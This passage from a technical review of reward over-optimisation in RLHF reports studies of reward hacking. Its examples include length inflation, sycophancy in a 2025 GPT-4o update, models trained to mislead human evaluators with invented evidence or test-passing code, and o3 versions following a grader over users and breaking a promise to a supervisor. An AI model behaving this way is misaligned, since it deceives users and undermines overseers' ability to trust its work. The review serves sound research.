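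The regressional effect arises when the proxy is the true reward plus noise. Picking the answers with the highest scores partly picks the answers with the luckiest noise, so they turn out less good than their scores suggest. Let X be the true reward and Z independent noise. Among answers with proxy reward s, the average true reward is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

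The formula is exact if the true reward X and the noise Z are both normally distributed, and approximately right if X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range. The ratio of variances is the average share of any extra proxy reward that comes from higher true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, an answer whose proxy reward is four points above average has a true reward that is, on average, two points above average.

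This effect alone cannot make quality fall. The variance ratio is always positive, so a higher score means a higher expected true reward, even if the improvement is small. The argument extends beyond normal distributions. Best-of-n and the KL-penalised solution both shift probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards, so they can lower average true reward only if there is some range of scores in which higher-scoring answers are worse on average. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves that no decline occurs in the special case where the reward equals true quality. Independent noise can create such a range of scores if it is heavy-tailed, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows for power-law noise with a thicker tail than the true reward.

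Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect, in which the relationship between proxy and true reward changes at extreme values. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

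A reward model can be forced to extrapolate even on answers that the reference policy is able to write. In their best-of-n experiments, Gao and colleagues sampled answers from the same starting policy that produced the reward model's training data, and gold reward still fell. The selected answers were outside the training data only because they were too rare for 90,000 comparisons to cover well.

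The causal effect occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but does not produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length it, and adding words then raises the score without adding information. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as intervening on the proxy without affecting the goal. The effect should matter more for RL than for best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among answers the reference policy wrote, and the longer ones probably are more informative, whereas RL can teach a policy to pad. Gao and colleagues expected the causal effect to look much like the regressional one in their data.

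The adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also links these effects to the coefficients of its laws. It attributes the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward against d to the regressional effect, and β mostly to the extremal effect. On this reading, β falls as reward models get larger because larger models extrapolate better. The experiments did not separate the effects, so this remains an interpretation of the curves.

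### When must optimisation do harm?

Several theorems go beyond examples like the one above, but they establish different things and need different assumptions.

A reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the highest achievable true reward and the true reward the policy gets (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, 2024). This can happen even with a single prompt and a finite set of answers. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is exactly right except on one answer, which has a true reward of 0, a proxy reward of 1.1 and a reference probability of one in 10,000. The average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.00011, but a policy that maximises the proxy always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 1, the worst possible. Best-of-60,000 sampling, the largest setting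 that Gao and colleagues tried, would return that answer 99.8% of the time.

A small enough average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every answer. If each answer has a probability of at least p in the test data and the average absolute error is δ, then no single error can exceed δ/p, and the regret of maximising the proxy is at most 2δ/p. With rewards between 0 and 1 and p at one in a trillion, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Many possible answers from a language model are far rarer than one in a trillion, so covering them would require an even smaller average error.

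A stronger requirement would be that no improvement in proxy reward lowers true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. They prove that, on any set containing some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close to the best possible proxy reward, because that set meets the same condition.

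A reward model that is accurate on test data can fail when optimised because average reward, for one prompt, is a weighted sum of the answer probabilities. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of steepest increase. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small change in the probabilities raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses rooms at random, since any gain on the proxy makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a robot that has a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and never cleans the other rooms scores higher on the proxy than one that has a 50%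 chance of cleaning the attic and always cleans the kitchen (0.6 against 0.5), but its true reward is lower (0.6 against 1.5).

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Generating text of limited length fits these conditions if the state is the text so far. However, the policies a language model can represent do not meet the volume condition. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot represent every policy close to its own. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite policy sets without volume allow unhackable proxies.

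For finite sets of policies they reach the opposite conclusion, that a non-constant, unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which was that two policies in the set behave differently. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant reward ranks the policies either in their order along the line or in reverse, so no different but compatible ranking is possible.

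Hackability is a poor predictor of what training will do. The proxy in the three-answer example is hackable, yet mild optimisation against it improves the answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition even covers policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find.

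*Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer proxy also meets this definition. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.59, but the policy that maximises it earns a true reward of 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the reference policy.

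*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising a proxy that leaves out something people care about must eventually cause harm. In the paper's model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A resource constraint forces trade-offs between the attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

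Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximises the proxy, revenue plus engagement quality, shifts resources from diversity and well-being to those two. Utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

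By the general theorem, fully optimising the proxy pushes utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among feasible states at or above that level. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy value, so its utility must be below the given level. The proof assumes that pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually makes the state either infeasible or bad. This holds, for example, if utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, marginal costs stay above some positive minimum, and each attribute's benefit shrinks towards nothing relative to its resource cost as the attribute grows.

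Gao and colleagues note that the theorem's setting resembles a reward model that does not depend on a relevant feature. The resemblance is loose, because a reward model reads the whole answer, and RLHF with a KL penalty or early stopping never fully optimises the proxy. The theorem also gives no rate, so it cannot be used to predict when the decline begins.

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" allows four shapes for the best-of-n curve, including a steady rise. It therefore does not prove that true reward inevitably declines, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof of this.

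A synthetic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues is better evidence of how little error is needed for over-optimisation. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when only the top 5% of answers had this mismatch, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n returns an answer from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

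### A failure of generalisation or of measurement?

Researchers disagree about how to describe the fault. Gao and colleagues treat it mainly as a failure of generalisation, in which the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Lambert attributes it to the metric, which he writes in *Over Optimization* "was never quite right". In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he says, "It isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem."

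Part of the disagreement is verbal. Lambert's point is about the policy, whereas Gao and colleagues are discussing the reward model. What remains is an empirical question about where the reward errors come from. An answer's error is the sum of two gaps:

proxy − true = (proxy − labellers' judgement) + (labellers' judgement − true).

The first gap arises when the reward model mispredicts the labels, and the second when the labels mismeasure human preferences. These errors appear in an exponent, so their effects on the policy multiply.

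Much of the experimental evidence suggests that reward models fail because they mispredict labellers' preferences. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, the labellers themselves came to disagree with the reward model's scores. The gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues show that misprediction alone can cause over-optimisation, but they don't measure how much mismeasurement, where the labels fail to capture what people want, adds to the problem in practice.

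An experiment reported in Lambert's own chapter also supports the generalisation view. Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy's answers with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. Both models had learned from the same kind of labels, so a flaw in the labels cannot easily explain the gap between their scores. The gap probably understates the total error, because any mistake the two models share raises both scores.

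If misprediction is the main problem, better performance on held-out comparisons should give some protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They compared that loss with the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and found weak evidence that they are. Held-out loss is more informative than accuracy because it depends on the size of each score gap as well as its direction, but it is still an average over ordinary answers.

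The clearest case of mismeasurement is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it validated nearly anything users said. According to Lambert's lecture, which describes OpenAI's post-mortem, the training had used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the primary ones. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Some expert testers thought that it "felt off", but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. We can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the ratings, because several rewards were acting at once and this was not a controlled experiment. But the users' preference in the A/B tests suggests that the reward had predicted their immediate reactions well, in which case more ratings of the same kind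 would have reinforced the problem.

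## What do policies learn to exploit in practice?

Policies trained on real reward signals have learned to write longer answers, agree with users' mistakes and argue convincingly for wrong answers. They have also learned to format answers as lists, copy text and write overly short summaries, and these habits persist even when developers combine several reward models. Researchers established the cause of some behaviours by changing the reward or its training data and seeing the behaviour change, and inferred the cause of others from records of how the model was trained.

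### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Answers in the same band have similar lengths, so length can explain very little of a gain within it.

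| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The shares for WebGPT and Stack are rough because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths before and after training closer, and the shares were then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

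The policies in the last row of the table were rewarded only for approaching a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. A panel of annotators simulated with language models judged their answers about as good as those from ordinary PPO. Any preference for length among the annotators can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy add descriptive detail instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

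The bias toward longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. In the data, the longer answer won 56 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. When the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.55 to 0.72. Most comparisons were hard for the reward models to learn. The longer answer had won most of the comparisons they predicted confidently, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on comparisons the shorter answer had won.

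Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to control length during PPO, including a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and discarding long answers. Answers were still longer than the starting model's, the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO, and some runs failed to learn. Changing the comparisons worked better on Stack, where the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and they beat ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. This shows that the imbalance had been a cause of the longer answers on Stack. Balancing the comparisons also reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 62% to 53%, close to guessing, and barely changed the correlation with length on RLCD.

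### Removing length from the reward

Later methods separate length from quality more directly. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that does not, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. The resulting policies produced better responses at a given length, whether they were trained with PPO or another algorithm, ReMax.

Length bias remains a problem with newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-8B and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Standard GRPO doubled the average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Most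 of the extra length was therefore not needed for a high score.

A policy can exploit length bias even when the reward model passed a test for it before training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that correcting a reasoning model's reward models in advance often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. The developers therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the reward models whenever the policy began lengthening its answers to gain reward.

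Removing one bias can also make another problem worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened answers as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without a length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

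The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, which the reward model also scored highly. A simpler possibility is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discouraged.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction worked or shifted the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test answer. A correction can remove length's influence on the reward for the test answers, while optimisation produces new answers in which length, confidence and reward are related differently. They surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule this out. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy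 and correctness.

### Agreeing with users' mistakes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the chance that the reference policy agrees with it. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem,

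change in chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z(x),

where m_agree is the average of exp(reward/λ) over answers that agree, m_correct is the same average over answers that don't, and Z(x) is the average over all answers.

Suppose every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every answer that does not, and λ = 0.5. A policy that originally agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time. One that originally agreed 0.1% of the time would agree only 0.7% of the time, so a model that rarely gives in to a false belief is much less affected. The averages are also sensitive to extremes, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make strong optimisation increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average.

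Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for agreement to the labellers' comparisons. If labellers favour answers that affirm a user's position, the reward model learns to do so too. In their experiments, agreeing with a false belief earned a higher reward than correcting it on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. A reward model can therefore favour corrections on most prompts and still make a policy more sycophantic on many others.

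OpenAI's first account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but were made at once. They included new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one was a reward based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment, so the role of the ratings remains an inference.

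None of the offline tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of this was the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users in the moment. Expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the users who tried it had responded well.

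OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### A habit traced to one reward signal

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more direct evidence about a stranger habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger and easier to trace with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

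The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing the words. The comparison held the task constant, so this is good evidence that the reward favoured the habit.

How the habit spread is less certain. The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which suggests that reusing model-written answers had reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction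 discouraging goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

Some behaviour that people blame on RLHF may have little to do with reward errors. In 2023, when chatbots refused harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Linux process, critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert attributes these refusals mainly to developers' guidelines for the training data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt. A policy that refuses because its developers wanted more caution is doing what they rewarded, even if they misjudged how much caution users would accept.

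### Persuading evaluators without being right

When human judges make predictable mistakes, a policy can learn to exploit the judges as well as the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on reading comprehension and programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the programming task, the reward depended only on whether a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

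The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers the model gave before and after PPO, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. In the table, the rate of wrong answers approved covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

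| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

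Evaluators did not put less effort into judging the later answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This shows that the flawed rewards caused the effect in their experiments.

The reading experiments were less realistic than they appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code cut most passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples, as judged by GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, so the main thing it could learn was to be persuasive.

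Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing passages. But when they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

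They did not repeat the human study or retrain the task-specific and programming models. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The results from Wen and colleagues therefore show that RLHF can teach persuasion when the reward cannot measure correctness, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

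A policy could still exploit a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers, 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished wrong ones, and the reward equals these approval rates. Suppose also that the reference policy gives these answers 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy is correct 78% of the time, up from 50%, because it has mostly stopped giving clumsy wrong answers. At λ = 0.02, it is correct only 6% of the time, because it gives mostly polished wrong answers. Approval rises from 58% under the reference policy to 82% at λ = 0.1 and 89% at λ = 0.02. Collecting more labels from the same evaluators would give more precise estimates of the approval rates but wouldn't change the result. Evaluators with more time or better tools could change it if they approved fewer of the polished wrong answers.

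### Pursuing what the grader rewards

A policy can acquire all of these habits without representing the grader at all, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A policy that works out what its grader rewards could exploit the grader's errors more deliberately, though Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

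A model that follows users' preferences and one that follows the grader's behave identically when the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing a Python loop and users who preferred another, and the second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies then wrote code in the style that their own documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader over the users.

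The researchers described both sides' preferences because, in early trials that described only one side's, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They kept the preferences out of the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

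Another test put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

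The late version's rate was already close to this 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it much more dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed the rate much more, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task done. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar difference between early and late versions.

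Because the researchers controlled what the documents said, the experiment shows that the documents changed the model's behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to them is weaker, since it comes from stages of a single run, but results from other models support this claim. Training an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

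Most of these tests were coding tasks, and the documents on coding style described an automated code grader. Højmark and colleagues did not train a policy against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, or measure whether answer quality fell as the reward model's score rose. Their definition of a grader includes reward models, so a policy that seeks a grader's approval might also exploit a reward model's errors. The experiment did not test whether such a policy would over-optimise sooner than predicted by the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

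## How well do reward models judge prompts and answers unlike their training data?

In RLHF, the reward model scores answers from a policy that keeps changing, often to prompts outside the reward model's training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of change. Prompt shift is a change in the prompts, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to judge summaries of news articles. Response shift is a change in the answers to the same kind of prompt, for example because a different model wrote them. Reinforcement learning always causes some response shift because it changes the policy that writes the answers.

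Most tests of these shifts measure accuracy on fixed sets of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%.

### Changed answers reduce accuracy more than changed prompts

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on human comparisons of English summaries. They translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

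| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompts and answers | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, while translating the prompts removed only 9%.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. For example, scoring one answer a point above another implies 73% confidence that it is the better answer, so a well-calibrated reward model is right in 73% of such cases. LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more comparisons.

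To vary the size of the shift, they also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed many words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The original labels may no longer apply to such garbled answers, so these results are hard to interpret. Translating the texts gave results similar to changing about 15% of the words.

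Newer reward models still lose accuracy under similar shifts. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated chatbot answers. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. Average accuracy fell by 8.7 points, from 75.2% to 66.5%, compared with a fall of 6.6 points for translated answers in the 2023 test. The two tests used different data, so the larger fall doesn't show that newer reward models are more fragile.

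Training can reduce this sensitivity. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that a reward model trained to score paraphrases alike lost less accuracy when its inputs were transformed. The training also helped with transformations very different from paraphrasing, but not on safety questions, probably because the training data contained none.

### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

A reward model that ignored the prompt entirely would be equally accurate whatever the prompt, so the small effect of translating prompts does not necessarily show that reward models handle unfamiliar prompts well. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected.

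*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can produce a reward model that ranks answers the same way whatever the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers grows. A given pair of answers usually appears in the data with only one prompt, so the model can widen the gap by learning which answers look better in general. Nothing in the data penalises it for keeping the same ranking under another prompt.

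One test used QRM-Llama3-8B and answers from two of its training datasets. When each prompt was replaced with others from the same dataset, the gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. Keeping the original ranking is a mistake when the new prompt reverses the correct one, but for most random prompts both answers are off topic, so it is not clearly a mistake.

Suppose a reward model compares two answers, a polished sentence naming Paris and just "Rome". It scores the Paris answer 2.0 points higher when the question is about the capital of France, and still scores it 1.6 points higher when the question is about the capital of Italy. A test with only the France question would count this reward model as correct.

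Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two answers into two parts:

gap(x, y₁, y₂) = prompt-free gap(y₁, y₂) + prompt-related gap(x, y₁, y₂).

The prompt-free gap is the same for every prompt. They define it as the number g for which

average of σ(gap(x, y₁, y₂) − g) = 1/2,

where the average runs over the prompts that could have produced the two answers. Once g is subtracted, what remains favours neither answer unless the prompt is known. If the questions about France and Italy are equally likely, g is 1.8, because σ(0.2) and σ(−0.2) average to 1/2. The prompt-related gaps are then +0.2 for France and −0.2 for Italy. They point the right way but are too small to change the ranking. A reward model with gaps of +2 and −2 would have a prompt-free gap of zero.

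Calculating g for real data involves sampling prompts from the dataset and weighting each by how likely it is to lead to both answers. Binary search can then find g because the average falls steadily as g rises. This method requires no additional reward model.

A large prompt-free gap can be correct, since a coherent answer is better than gibberish for almost any prompt, but it can also come from a preference for length or formatting. Mao and colleagues train first on comparisons where the gap is small or negative and postpone the rest, because more training on a comparison where the gap already strongly favours the chosen answer may only strengthen the bias.

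The reward models were trained on 300,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Prioritising the data raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that also changes the training data to remove biases, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether the reward model had learned to use the prompt. The researchers took comparisons from Reddit, changed some of the prompts to request the longest or shortest possible answer, and reversed the preferred answer to match. A reward model that uses the prompt can learn both the original and the reversed preferences. Adding the reversed comparisons cut RewardBench accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4% with ordinary training, but accuracy was 51.6% with prioritised data. The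 gain came partly from giving the original comparisons priority over the reversed ones, which were easier to learn.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer and uses the result to tie the reward more closely to the prompt.

### Features that go along with following instructions

A reward model can take the prompt as input and still learn the wrong thing from it. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models learn to judge if an answer follows the prompt's instructions. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair, and tested it on the other.

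Reward models often did well on tasks that seemed unrelated to their training. One based on LLaMA-30B, trained on Python programming problems, chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. This might suggest that it had learned a general idea of following instructions.

Other pairs of datasets test that idea with prompts where the answer that follows the instruction differs from the one that is attractive for another reason. A simplified example is a prompt to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, reward models often favoured the answer that broke the instruction. They also favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the prompt was an explicit request for inaccurate ones.

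In ordinary training data, the answer that follows the instruction also tends to be accurate, helpful and similar to text on the internet. The comparisons alone do not show which of these features the labels are meant to reward. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned features correlated with following instructions.

They looked for the feature by comparing the reward model's choices with those of a simple rule, which picks the answer that the pretrained language model predicts better. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the test comparisons and was correct on 66%. However, it does not seem to have learned the rule itself. If it had, the two should have shared more mistakes when the rule worked well on the training data, but the correlation was weak (0.2). The experiments therefore show that the reward models learned something other than following instructions,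 but they don't identify what.

Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, generalised better to unfamiliar tasks but not, on average, to the tests that separated following instructions from other features. These results suggest that size alone does not determine what a reward model learns from ambiguous data, although larger reward models did delay over-optimisation in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

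High accuracy on familiar data did not guarantee good generalisation either. On 15 of the hardest dataset pairs, standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy when the training and test data were of the same kind. A method that uses a single direction in the model's internal activity reached only 86%, but it generalised better when the training and test data differed. Even so, its accuracy was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs.

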